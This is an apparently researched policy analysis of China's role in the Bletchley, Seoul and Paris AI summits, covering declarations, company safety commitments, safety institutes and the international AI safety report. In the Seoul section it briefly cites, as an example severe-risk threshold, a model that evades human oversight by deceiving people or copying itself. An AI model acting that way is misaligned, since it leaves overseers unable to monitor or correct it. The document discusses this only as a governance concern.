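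So Wu almost certainly attended the ministers' meeting and not the leaders' session. British documents place China outside the testing agreement, and Reuters reported the Chinese ministry as claiming only that Wu was at a ministerial meeting. The Reuters headline went further and put China in a *leaders'* meeting. When the same ten countries and the European Union met again in Seoul in 2024, they traced the testing statement to the "Bletchley Leaders' Session" (UK government, *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science*, 2024). A British attendance list for Donelan's meeting would settle the matter, but one is still missing.

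Reuters mentioned several possible reasons for China's low profile, including protocol, since Wu was junior to the leaders in Sunak's group, and the fact that China did not back the testing agreement, which the Chinese ministry declined to explain. Dowden had already given a stronger explanation than either. He told Bloomberg TV that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, "so it might not be appropriate for China to join". Hunt had also announced the limits in advance. There is no sign that Britain ever offered China the testing text, so China may not have had a chance to refuse it.

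The photographs may have mattered as much as the meetings. On the first day, Wu spoke on a stage with Donelan and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and pictures of the three were published around the world. On the second day, Britain's allies posed for a separate photograph without him. Sunak could therefore show those who wanted China involved that he had included it, and reassure others that he had kept it out of sensitive discussions.

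### What Wu said

Wu's speech in the opening session was mostly conciliatory. He said China was willing to "enhance dialogue and communication in AI safety with all sides", according to the official translation in NBC DFW's *China says it will back global consensus on AI* (2023). He also offered to contribute to an international mechanism with broad participation. Xinhua's *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* reported that the delegation used the summit to promote the Global AI Governance Initiative, then two weeks old, and asked for more representation of developing countries.

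Two of his points were less comfortable for the Americans. Wu said that all nations had the right to develop and use AI, which Bill Drexel, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, took as a reference to US chip controls. Wu also called for countries to make AI available to the public "on open source terms", as Horsfall quotes him.

That second point was in tension with what came out of Zeng's roundtable the same day. According to the summary in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), which British officials had discussed with the chairs, nobody can withdraw an open model with dangerous abilities after its release, and this "merits particular concern". The participants also saw benefits in open models, including transparency and research. Still, Chinese guests at a summit do not always speak for Beijing, since Zeng, a Chinese scientist, had chaired a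 discussion that produced one of the main arguments against the position his own government's minister had just taken.

### The Bletchley Declaration

The 28 countries and the European Union endorsed the declaration on the first day. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) defines frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, along with some narrower systems that could also cause harm. It describes the risks of intentional misuse and of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", which roughly means that an AI system pursues something its makers did not want. The main concerns it lists are cybersecurity, biotechnology and the spread of disinformation.

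The declaration's strongest sentence refers to the "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". It was notable in 2023 for the Chinese and American governments to endorse this language, though it was weaker than much of the talk around the summit. Sunak had quoted a warning about human extinction in his speech, but the declaration does not use the words "extinction" or "existential".

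The declaration commits its signatories to little. Their agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and develop "respective risk-based policies" at home. They also resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to keep up a global dialogue, and they looked forward to meeting again in 2024. The declaration creates no budget, no new institution and no way to check what governments do. The governments assign companies that develop frontier AI a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only "encourage" them to be open about their plans. A government could comply with nearly all of this by continuing what it was already doing. Ivana Bartoletti, the chief privacy officer at the Indian company Wipro, welcomed the declaration but hoped for "real teeth" at the next summit.

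The text was acceptable to both Beijing and Washington mostly because of its qualifications. The governments twice allow for differences based on "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". China could read this as respect for its political system, and the United States as freedom to rely on voluntary promises from its companies. The governments also refer five times, with small variations, to existing international forums "and other relevant initiatives". For China, the existing forums are above all the UN, while "other relevant initiatives" leaves room for the G7 and Washington's own arrangements with its allies.

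The text also reflects some of each government's priorities. For China, it includes help for developing countries with AI capacity, a promise to bridge the digital divide, and six uses of the word "inclusive". For the United States, it includes the focus on frontier safety, an acknowledgement that governments should consider "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and explicit approval for cooperation in smaller groups.

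The declaration's omissions probably mattered more. It mentions human rights three times, in general terms that China has accepted in UN texts before, but it doesn't mention democracy, surveillance, censorship or export controls. It also doesn't mention open models or a right to develop AI, so it includes neither of Wu's two pointed remarks.

As chair, Britain could also put contentious material in its own account of the discussions, the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), which needed nobody else's endorsement. It recorded there that some participants saw a threat to democracy and human rights, that some wanted developers to prove models safe before releasing them, and that participants debated open models. The summary also mentions China's Global AI Governance Initiative favourably, as one of several national efforts. A chair's summary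 lets a host put such points on record without risking the declaration, but they carry only the host's authority.

In his closing speech, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) said that some people had opposed inviting China, others had thought an agreement with it impossible, and "both were wrong". He was plainly right about the second group. But Truss had predicted that China would not keep its promises, not that it would refuse to sign, and the declaration commits China to so little that compliance would hardly test her prediction.

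He also said that every nation at the summit had signed. New Zealand was on the guest list but joined the declaration only in October 2024, so an invitation did not guarantee an endorsement, even from a friendly government.

### Did it change anything in China?

In *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, Singer (2024), who works on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called the invitation a "politically challenging but ultimately correct decision". Singer reported that Chinese leaders were repeatedly praising the summit. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had since called for measures to prevent loss of human control over AI. In 2024 the Communist Party's central leadership also called for a system to oversee AI safety, in its main document on long-term economic plans.

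These developments are real, but they are hard to attribute to Bletchley Park. On 26 October 2023, before the summit met, Andrew Yao and other prominent Chinese scientists co-signed a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that officials had cleared it in advance. If so, at least part of the Chinese government was already willing to let scientists voice such concerns. Drexel also suggested that taking part in safety discussions might give Beijing more time to develop its own AI. Praise for a summit that treated China as a leading AI power is not very strong evidence either way.

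The summit did not noticeably improve relations between China and the United States. Drexel said that anyone who thought it showed the two coming together would "miss the forest for the trees", because Washington had just tightened its chip controls again. Robert Trager of Oxford University, who later worked on the briefing by Velasco and colleagues, was more hopeful. He pointed out that the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1968, while they were enemies. But that treaty created binding duties and relied on international inspectors, and nobody at Bletchley Park had proposed either for AI.

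### Who else was missing

Sunak's critics at home thought the guest list too generous, but Lehuedé, a researcher at Cambridge, thought it far too narrow. He objected that Sunak was promising a "truly global" expert panel after inviting only a few countries. He also thought misuse and loss of control were the wrong themes for people already affected by AI. His examples included residents of a Santiago district who were fighting a Google data centre in an area of severe drought, and workers in Kenya who earned less than two dollars an hour labelling data for AI systems.

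Lehuedé contrasted this with China, whose new Initiative covered more subjects and courted developing countries. The comparison is slightly generous to China, because publishing an initiative that welcomes everyone is easier than running a 150-person meeting. Britain did invite Brazil, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda, and Chile was among the countries that endorsed the declaration. The day-one roundtables also covered inequality and other social harms. But apart from Australia, Singapore and South Korea, every country in the leaders' group was a G7 member. Few of the developing countries that endorsed the declaration took part in the session where governments and companies discussed how to test the models.

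The industry list was lopsided too, with half of the 40 companies and trade bodies headquartered in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023). Computer Weekly's *AI Safety Summit* reported that trade unions and campaign groups widely called the summit a "missed opportunity", partly because it focused on speculative future risks.

This criticism also matters for China, because a government that wants to lead the developing countries on AI benefits whenever a Western host seems to ignore them. Inviting China did not remove that advantage, and Wu used his time on stage to speak for the countries that were not there.

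### The International AI Safety Report

The summit's most durable product was a scientific report. Sunak had proposed it in his October speech and modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that periodically assesses climate science. On the summit's second day, 29 countries and the European Union agreed to support a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. Britain appointed Yoshua Bengio to chair it and provided the staff.

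The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) sets out the terms. Bengio and a group of academics would summarise existing research, without doing their own or making policy recommendations. An Expert Advisory Panel, with representatives from the countries at the summit and other partners, would advise them.

These terms made the report easy for China to support, since China could nominate an expert without accepting any particular finding or policy. They also gave China little control over the text. In the IPCC, governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line, and any of them can hold up a sentence. Bengio's report did not need this approval, and the UK government later stated that neither governments nor industry had any influence over the content.

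The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* was ready in interim form for the Seoul summit in May 2024. By then its panel had members from 30 countries, the European Union and the UN, according to DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight*. China's representative was Zeng, who had chaired the roundtable on sudden leaps in ability. The first full edition followed at the Paris summit in February 2025. A second came out in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit, and China still had a nominee on the panel.

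China nominated a panel member because of an agreement at the summit. This was a small step, but outsiders can verify it, unlike most of what is in the declaration. The nomination also kept one Chinese expert in regular contact with the authors between summits, whether or not the next host invited China.

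## Seoul, 2024: China attends but does not endorse, and a Chinese company signs

South Korea and Britain jointly hosted the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 and invited China on much the same terms as Britain had for Bletchley Park. They kept the Bletchley invitation list and let China into only one of the two main meetings, according to *The AI Seoul Summit*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. This time the Chinese government attended but endorsed nothing, while Zhipu AI, a Chinese company, signed a set of safety commitments alongside OpenAI and Google.

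### Shared hosting in a different order

Within a week of the Bletchley Park summit, South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT was presenting the country's own summit as a step towards becoming "a global leader in normative discussions on AI" (*MSIT announces the results of the Ministry's attendance*, 2023). South Korea planned only a "mini virtual summit" between Bletchley and a full summit in France.

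President Yoon Suk Yeol and Rishi Sunak co-chaired an online meeting of leaders on the first day. South Korea's presidential office said the hosts had invited the leaders of the G7, Australia and Singapore, along with the UN, the EU and a few companies, according to The Public's Radio's *World leaders seek unity on AI at virtual summit*. Ministers from a wider group met in person in Seoul the next day. South Korea's foreign ministry held an AI Global Forum at the same venue that day, and Seoul hosted a separate military AI summit in September, so "the Seoul summit" can refer to any of several meetings.

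A South Korean official told reporters beforehand that China would not participate in the virtual session (Lee, 2024, *Global AI summit in Seoul aims to forge new regulatory agreements*). China may not have turned the session down, because CSIS reports that its invitation covered only the ministers' meeting, and the presidential office did not name China among the leaders' guests.

The hosts reversed the order of the British summit's meetings, which may have mattered. At Bletchley Park the wider group, including China, agreed its declaration before the smaller group met. In Seoul the smaller group met first, so the leaders had already agreed a declaration without China by the time the Chinese delegates met with the ministers.

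### Three texts

The summit produced two government texts and one company text, and accounts of China's role often mix them up.

| Text | Who was asked | Who agreed | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Declaration, 21 May | Governments in the leaders' session | 10 countries and the EU | Not in the session |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 21 May | Leading AI companies | 16 companies, later 20 | Zhipu AI signed, but no government did |
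| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May | The wider group of governments | 27 countries and the EU | Attended but did not endorse |

In the Seoul Declaration, the leaders added innovation and inclusivity to safety as aims of the summit series, and attached an annex on cooperation between government institutes that test AI. The declaration appears with the other government texts in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

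The ministers were more specific, agreeing to work out shared thresholds at which a frontier model's abilities would pose "severe risks" without adequate safeguards, and to discuss proposals at the next summit in France. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* gives their examples: a model that meaningfully helps someone make chemical or biological weapons, and one that evades human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. The agreement went further than the Bletchley Declaration but was also non-binding.

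The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists 20 participating governments, and China is the only one that did not endorse the ministerial statement. Eight countries that did endorse it, including Chile and Kenya, are not on the list. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, did not endorse the Seoul statement, but they are not on the list either.

Even specialists have misreported China's part in the summit. China is not on the official British list of signatories to the ministerial statement, or on the list in the Japanese Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), but the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *President Yoon at Seoul AI Summit 2024* (2024) reports that Chinese representatives signed. Elmgren and Guest, in *Where’s China’s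 AI Safety Institute?*, write that China did not sign a joint statement "for countries in attendance" about a network of safety institutes, but that statement was the annex to the leaders' declaration, and China was not in the leaders' session.

### Why China may have held back

Beijing does not appear to have explained its decision in public, so any account of its reasons is inference. The UK government reported only that China "engaged in today's discussions on AI safety" and that it looked forward to more such discussions.

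China was willing to engage on AI that spring, including with the United States. It co-sponsored a US-led resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly in 2024, as Siddiqui and colleagues note, and held its first official talks on AI with the United States about a week before the Seoul summit. The risks listed in the ministerial statement are also unlikely to be why China did not endorse it, since four months later TC260 included several of them in the first edition of its own Framework.

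The order of the meetings is a more plausible reason. The ministers promised to carry out the themes of the leaders' declaration, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). By endorsing their statement, China would have accepted a supporting role in a plan that the United States and its allies had agreed on the day before. In its own Initiative the previous October, China had objected to "exclusive groups".

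China may also have disliked the thresholds themselves. A general statement that AI could be catastrophic doesn't commit a government to anything, but an agreed threshold gives other governments a standard for judging its companies. Both explanations could be true, and a record of the negotiations might show which mattered more. Siddiqui and colleagues conclude more cautiously that China's absence suggests some limits to the consensus reached at Bletchley Park.

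### What the companies promised

The companies' text was more demanding than either government text. Its main promise was that each company would publish a safety framework focused on severe risks by the summit in France, almost nine months later. The full wording is in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in AGORA, a database of AI governance documents.

A signatory had to assess the risks of its frontier models before releasing them and, "as appropriate", before and during training. It had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. It also had to explain how it chose the thresholds, give specific examples and monitor how close its models were to crossing them.

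The framework also had to set out what the company would do if a model crossed a risk threshold. Suppose a company decides it would be intolerable for a model to guide a novice through making a nerve agent, and tests show that its new model can do this. The company might train the model to refuse such requests, add filters and protect the weights against theft. If the risk is still above the threshold, the company has promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

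The remaining promises were about accountability. Companies would assign staff and money to the work and report publicly on how they carried it out, except where disclosure would increase the risk or reveal disproportionately sensitive commercial information. They would still share the withheld details with "trusted actors", including their home governments, as appropriate.

Under these commitments, each company set its own thresholds, judged for itself whether a model had crossed them, and could change its approach later if it published the reasons. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, Yoshua Bengio welcomed the commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures".

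### Zhipu's signature

Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original 16. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and it makes the GLM models. In the British announcement, its chief executive, Peng Zhang, spoke of a "crucial responsibility of ensuring AI safety". The scientists Zhang Ya-Qin and Yi Zeng praised the commitments in the same announcement.

Zhipu is not on the official list of participants, while Tencent is listed but did not sign. The hosts therefore got a Chinese developer to sign without its government's endorsement, and apparently without the company taking part in the ministers' meeting. This would be hard to do in a treaty between states.

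Beijing still had a possible role, because the commitments define a company's home government as that of the country where it has its headquarters. Zhipu could therefore consult the Chinese government about its thresholds and give it details that it kept from everyone else. Neither Britain nor South Korea gained any right to see those details.

By January 2025, several Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu, had signed a set of safety commitments from a Chinese industry alliance, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)*. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found the language close to that of the Seoul text, with promises to test models for severe threats, be open about the models' abilities and set up internal safety teams. It hoped that more Chinese companies would also sign the Seoul version.

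Two more Chinese companies, MiniMax and 01.AI, joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The American companies Nvidia and Magic joined with them, bringing the total to 20 signatories, three of them Chinese (MLex, 2025).

### Who kept the promise

METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, keeps a public count of the frameworks. It had found 12 by March, a few weeks after the deadline (METR, 2025). The table follows the fuller breakdown in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

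| Result | Original 16 signatories | Joined in February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI (as a draft) | Magic, Nvidia |
| Published something narrower | IBM, Samsung | None |
| Published no framework | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |

The deadline probably had some effect. When Adan, Guest and Araujo wrote *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), three months before the deadline, they knew of frameworks from only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Those three companies were already working on such policies before or around the time of the Seoul summit, so the commitments deserve little credit for them. They deserve more credit for the other companies' frameworks, several of which came from companies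 that had previously said much less about severe risks.

None of the three Chinese signatories published a framework by the deadline, compared with 12 of the other 17. This is a poor result for those who hoped company pledges could make up for the government's missing endorsement. But three companies is a very small sample, and two of them, 01.AI and MiniMax, had signed only days before the deadline. Mistral, the leading AI company in the next summit's host country, also missed the deadline, which carried no penalty.

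METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still listed the same 12 companies when it was updated that December. It is unclear whether any of the Chinese signatories has published a framework in 2026. METR also warns that listing a framework does not mean endorsing it, and publishing a framework does not prove that a company follows it.

Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has since grown much larger. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, with a market value of $7 billion, according to CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI has also tested the abilities, security and safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Such tests can show how a released model behaves, but they can't show what Z.ai would do if it found an unreleased model too dangerous, which a framework should set out.

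The commitments may have had more influence through the law. Velasco and colleagues say the commitments provided a basis for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

### A network without China

The annex to the leaders' declaration led to the summit's other lasting product, an international network of AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States already had such institutes, other countries were setting them up, and in the annex the leaders expressed an ambition to link them. The Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) contains the mission statement that the network adopted in San Francisco that November.

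The network's members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not invited as a member, although some Chinese experts joined parts of the San Francisco meeting, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). Members keep their places from one meeting to the next, unlike a summit's guests, so being left out at the start has had a longer effect than being left out of a single summit would.

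China's lack of a national safety institute might have made its exclusion easier to justify, but having one cannot have been a strict condition of entry. Elmgren and Guest point out that Australia and Kenya had no institute at the time either, and both received invitations. Kenya had not even endorsed the leaders' text.

Elmgren and Guest suggest that the Chinese government had its own reasons to hesitate. Rival bodies in Beijing and Shanghai were competing for the national role, and the government risked embarrassment if it created an institute on a Western model and was then refused entry to a Western-led group. DigiChina lists similar possibilities and concludes that the full story "remains unclear".

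In February 2025, China presented a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). It brings together eight existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and a think tank under the industry ministry. On its website, it offered to represent China in dealings with safety institutes abroad. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* dismisses it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary from October 2025, treats it as a real safety institute with leading experts, but says it would struggle to turn the experts' standing into influence.

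The case for admitting CnAISDA is that tests are more useful when every major developer's country accepts the results. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024), published in a Chinese state newspaper, similarly argued that global norms needed China's involvement because of its role in the technology. Membership would also give foreign institutes one recognised contact, so they would not have to guess which Chinese body has the authority to speak.

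The case against including China in the network is that safety research can help a rival. This concern matters more in the network than at a summit because the network exists to exchange knowledge about testing. Companies might also give an institute less access if they expected its findings to reach Beijing.

Adan and colleagues proposed a compromise before the first meeting. Full members would vote and see everything, while China could become an associate with access to selected material, or individual Chinese institutions could join as observers. They also suggested short projects on a single subject, so that a failed collaboration would end with the project. Members could safely share much, including definitions of an AI incident and software for running tests. The compromise seems a sensible place to start, but it would rank China below Kenya, which Beijing might find hard to accept.

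The network has since dropped the word "safety" from its name. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. British officials described the change as a new focus on the science of testing and linked it to public trust and the adoption of AI. The new name also suited the Trump administration, which, as Siddiqui and colleagues observe, avoids talking about "safety".

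China has so far not joined the network, although one that works on measurement might look easier for it to join than one that promotes safety policy. The same ten members met in Seoul in 2026. They completed their first guidance for independent testers, on choosing suitable tests, making results comparable and getting a model to show its full abilities, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Chinese testers can use the guidance because it is public, but China was not among the institutes that agreed it.

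## Paris, 2025: China endorses while the United States and Britain refuse

After two summits on the dangers of advanced AI, France wanted one about putting the technology to use. It held the AI Action Summit at the Grand Palais in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries, according to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, compared with 28 countries at Bletchley Park. China, which sent a vice-premier, endorsed the final statement, while the United States and Britain refused to.

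### A bigger summit with less about safety

The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists three aims: wider access to independent and reliable AI, AI that does less harm to the environment, and global governance that is effective and includes more countries. Working groups prepared the summit along five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety came under trust, along with disinformation and discrimination. France shared the chair with India, though no rule required it to, and India had members in all five groups and helped lead the one on governance.

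France said it invited so many countries because existing arrangements left most of them out. The *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* reports that only seven countries took part in all the major international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none. It names both the United States and China among the countries the organisers wanted in the discussion.

France also had commercial reasons. CSIS thought the long guest list made consensus much harder but helped to attract investors, and France announced commitments of more than €109 billion. President Emmanuel Macron promoted the country's nuclear power as a source of electricity for data centres. In the press kit, the organisers also worried that a few private companies controlled too much of the market, and wrote repeatedly about "strategic independence". Organisers with that worry had little reason to keep China out, though they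 did not describe it as a counterweight to the big American companies.

Most of the discussion of severe risks took place at side events, where Yoshua Bengio appeared regularly. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised safety frameworks by the summit, but CSIS noted that none presented one there. They used the summit to show new products.

### Xi's special representative

France had secured China's attendance nine months earlier, during President Xi Jinping's state visit in May 2024. In a joint declaration on AI, China said it was willing to take part in the Paris summit and help prepare it. In return, China invited France to a high-level meeting at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, according to Global Times' *China, France release joint declaration on AI governance, agreeing to work closer* (2024). The declaration came two weeks before the Seoul summit, where China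 endorsed nothing. Macron therefore avoided the public uncertainty over China's attendance that Rishi Sunak had faced in 2023, and he gained the Shanghai invitation for France.

China's delegation was also much more senior than the one it had sent to Bletchley Park, which was led by a vice-minister of science. Zhang Guoqing, who went to Paris, was a vice-premier, a member of the Communist Party's Politburo and Xi's special representative. Geopolitechs' *China's Vice Premier ZHANG Guoqing will attend Paris AI Action Summit* points out that Zhang was responsible for industry, information technology and workplace safety, and that his inspection tours in 2024 had included a robot maker and a car company. That background suited a summit about investment better than one about loss of control.

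Zhang's speech was conciliatory and fairly general. Xinhua's *China willing to promote AI development with other countries* (2025) reports that he presented Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, called for AI to benefit everyone and invited foreign developers to a conference in Shanghai later that month. In Xinhua's account of his private meeting with Zhang, Macron thanked Xi for sending an envoy and said that France upheld its strategic autonomy. Zhang also stood in the group photograph with the heads of state and government on the second day, whereas Britain's allies had posed without China at Bletchley Park.

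### The effect of DeepSeek

About three weeks before the summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open model that works through problems step by step before answering. It performed well, seemed to cost much less than American models, and shocked companies such as OpenAI.

R1 made it harder to treat China as having little to contribute. By the time of the Paris summit, people around the world were downloading a Chinese model, which gave Zhang some credibility in offering to share Chinese technology. R1's success also alarmed Washington. Fortune (2025) reported that DeepSeek's chatbot had already raised security concerns in the United States, and that critics saw China's support for open-source AI as a way of spreading its influence.

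France had invited China and chosen the summit's themes well before January, so R1 can't explain either decision. R1 may, however, have affected how China approached the summit. The Carnegie Endowment found that, after R1, Beijing gave more priority to AI as a source of economic growth but also began to speak more concretely about catastrophic risks.

### What the governments endorsed

The Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet sets six priorities: access to AI for more countries, AI that is "safe, secure and trustworthy", innovation without market concentration, good effects on jobs, environmental sustainability and better international coordination. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses.

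They attached only a few concrete measures to these priorities. Nine countries, including France, India, Germany and Kenya but not China, founded a platform to support public interest AI, for example by sharing data and computing power. The governments also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories on its effects on jobs. They repeated their commitment to start a UN dialogue on AI governance and a UN scientific panel.

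The Paris statement covers safety in one short paragraph. The governments praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there, and promised more work on transparency and on the risks AI poses to reliable information. They did not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control, or thresholds for severe risk, although ministers in Seoul had agreed to discuss proposals for such thresholds in France. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, urged countries not to sign. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the summit a "missed opportunity".

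China had good reasons to accept this text. It includes help for developing countries and a central role for the UN, and it lists the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as one of the next "milestones". The governments supported open models "in compliance with countries frameworks", which leaves room for Chinese censorship law. They also called for AI based on human rights and mentioned gender equality, but did not single out any government's practices.

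Counts of the endorsers differ because the published lists differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's website lists 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. The Élysée's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), which the French presidency released on the day, has 73 numbered entries, but it includes Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and adds UN bodies, campaign groups and the company Hugging Face. Cambodia may have joined late, since the Élysée said that more countries could still sign in the hours after the event. By either list, participants came from many more countries than endorsed the text, though not all of them represented governments.

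Beijing soon claimed more than the summit's statement supports. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on February 12, 2025* (2025), Guo said the statement "spoke highly" of China's work on a UN resolution about AI capacity. The statement only listed General Assembly resolutions among many existing initiatives and contained no praise for China. Few people in China were likely to check the original, so a vague declaration can be useful to a government at home even if it gained little in the negotiations.

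### Two refusals for different reasons

The United States did not explain its refusal at first, Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill reported for Reuters. Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* cites an official at the talks who said that the language on multilateralism had put the Americans off. CSIS adds that they reportedly disliked the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These accounts are second-hand, but they fit the politics of the Trump administration, which had taken office three weeks earlier. A source close to the organisers told reporters that the refusal was expected, according to PYMNTS.

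Britain explained its refusal. A spokesperson told the Financial Times that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough on "harder questions around national security". SiliconANGLE (2025) quotes another comment that the decision "is not about the U.S." PYMNTS cites a British government source who said Britain had been unable to amend some of the wording.

France could hardly have satisfied both governments with the same changes, because the United States apparently wanted the declaration to say less about global governance, while Britain wanted it to be clearer on the subject. Neither government is reported to have cited China's endorsement as a reason for refusing.

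France published the statement despite the refusals, because the host of an AI summit can list just the governments that agree. In a forum that works by consensus, one large country might have blocked the text or forced a rewrite. The drawback for France was that the refusals dominated the news.

### Vance's warning and China's answer

JD Vance, the American vice-president, addressed the leaders on the second day. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He spent much of the speech attacking European regulation, especially the EU's rules on online content and data protection.

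Vance then turned to authoritarian governments that use AI for censorship, surveillance and propaganda, apparently meaning China above all. Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reports that he promised to work with allies to "close pathways to adversaries" seeking advanced AI. He told the other governments that partnering with such regimes never pays off in the long run, and gave the examples of cheap security cameras and 5G equipment, which he said authoritarian governments had heavily subsidised. According to the transcript published by Grabien, he said buying them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master" that would try to seize its information infrastructure. In those quoted remarks he was warning about technology and partnerships, not about attending summits with such governments, and his own government had sent him to this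 one, which a Chinese vice-premier also attended.

The next day, a reporter from the news agency AFP asked the Chinese Foreign Ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, about the speech. Guo did not mention Vance or the United States in his reply. He said that China took AI safety seriously and wanted AI technologies to be open-source. He added that it opposed "drawing lines along ideological difference", stretching the idea of national security too far and politicising trade and technology. China had already made most of these objections in its 2023 Initiative.

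Because the United States refused to sign, China could present itself as the more cooperative power by endorsing a statement with few obligations. Two days later, Cao (2025) wrote in *China pursues AI to benefit all*, an article in the state newspaper China Daily, that the absence of the United States from the pledge made Xi's Initiative more relevant.

### The China AI Safety and Development Association

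China also used the summit to introduce the China AI Safety and Development Association, the group of eight institutions that serves as its counterpart to foreign safety institutes. On 11 February, the Association held an official side event on progress in AI technology and its applications. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and a Tsinghua institute organised it, according to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), published by the Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University.

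Unlike its English name, its Chinese name puts development before safety and does not suggest a single organisation. It translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English name looks better suited to foreign safety institutes, the audience China wanted to reach. DigiChina interpreted the launch as a bid for inclusion after the international network of institutes had started without China.

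At the side event, the Association published a six-point initiative on international cooperation in AI safety and development, according to MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* (2025), which calls the Association "semi-governmental". Experts on its panel mostly agreed that cooperation and transparency were needed. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, had made a similar appeal at another side event the day before, saying that AI safety governance should rise above geopolitical interference (Tsinghua CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025)).

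The Association's later record is modest. That summer's World AI Conference in Shanghai, which AI Frontiers describes as much more international than earlier editions, gave it another chance to meet foreign counterparts. France could put the Association on the summit programme, but it could not on its own admit China to the network of testing institutes.

### Did China's presence weaken the text?

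France may have got China's signature in Paris by accepting a statement with less content, as expected from the argument about breadth and depth. The record of the three summits seems at first to support this reading well.

| Text | Severe risks | China | United States and Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Names possible "catastrophic" harm | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 2024 | Plans shared thresholds for severe risks | Did not endorse | Endorsed |
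| Paris statement, 2025 | Mentions neither | Endorsed | Did not endorse |

China did not endorse the Seoul text, which included thresholds, but it endorsed the Paris text, which left them out. If France badly wanted China's endorsement, it might well have dropped the thresholds to get it. Britain's complaint about national security also fits this explanation, since governments are reluctant to discuss national security in a text they are negotiating with a rival.

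But China had also endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so France could have reused the declaration's language on catastrophic harm and reasonably expected China to accept it again. The summit's themes also point to France's preferences. The working groups had been meeting since the summer of 2024, and Macron wanted to talk about investment and progress.

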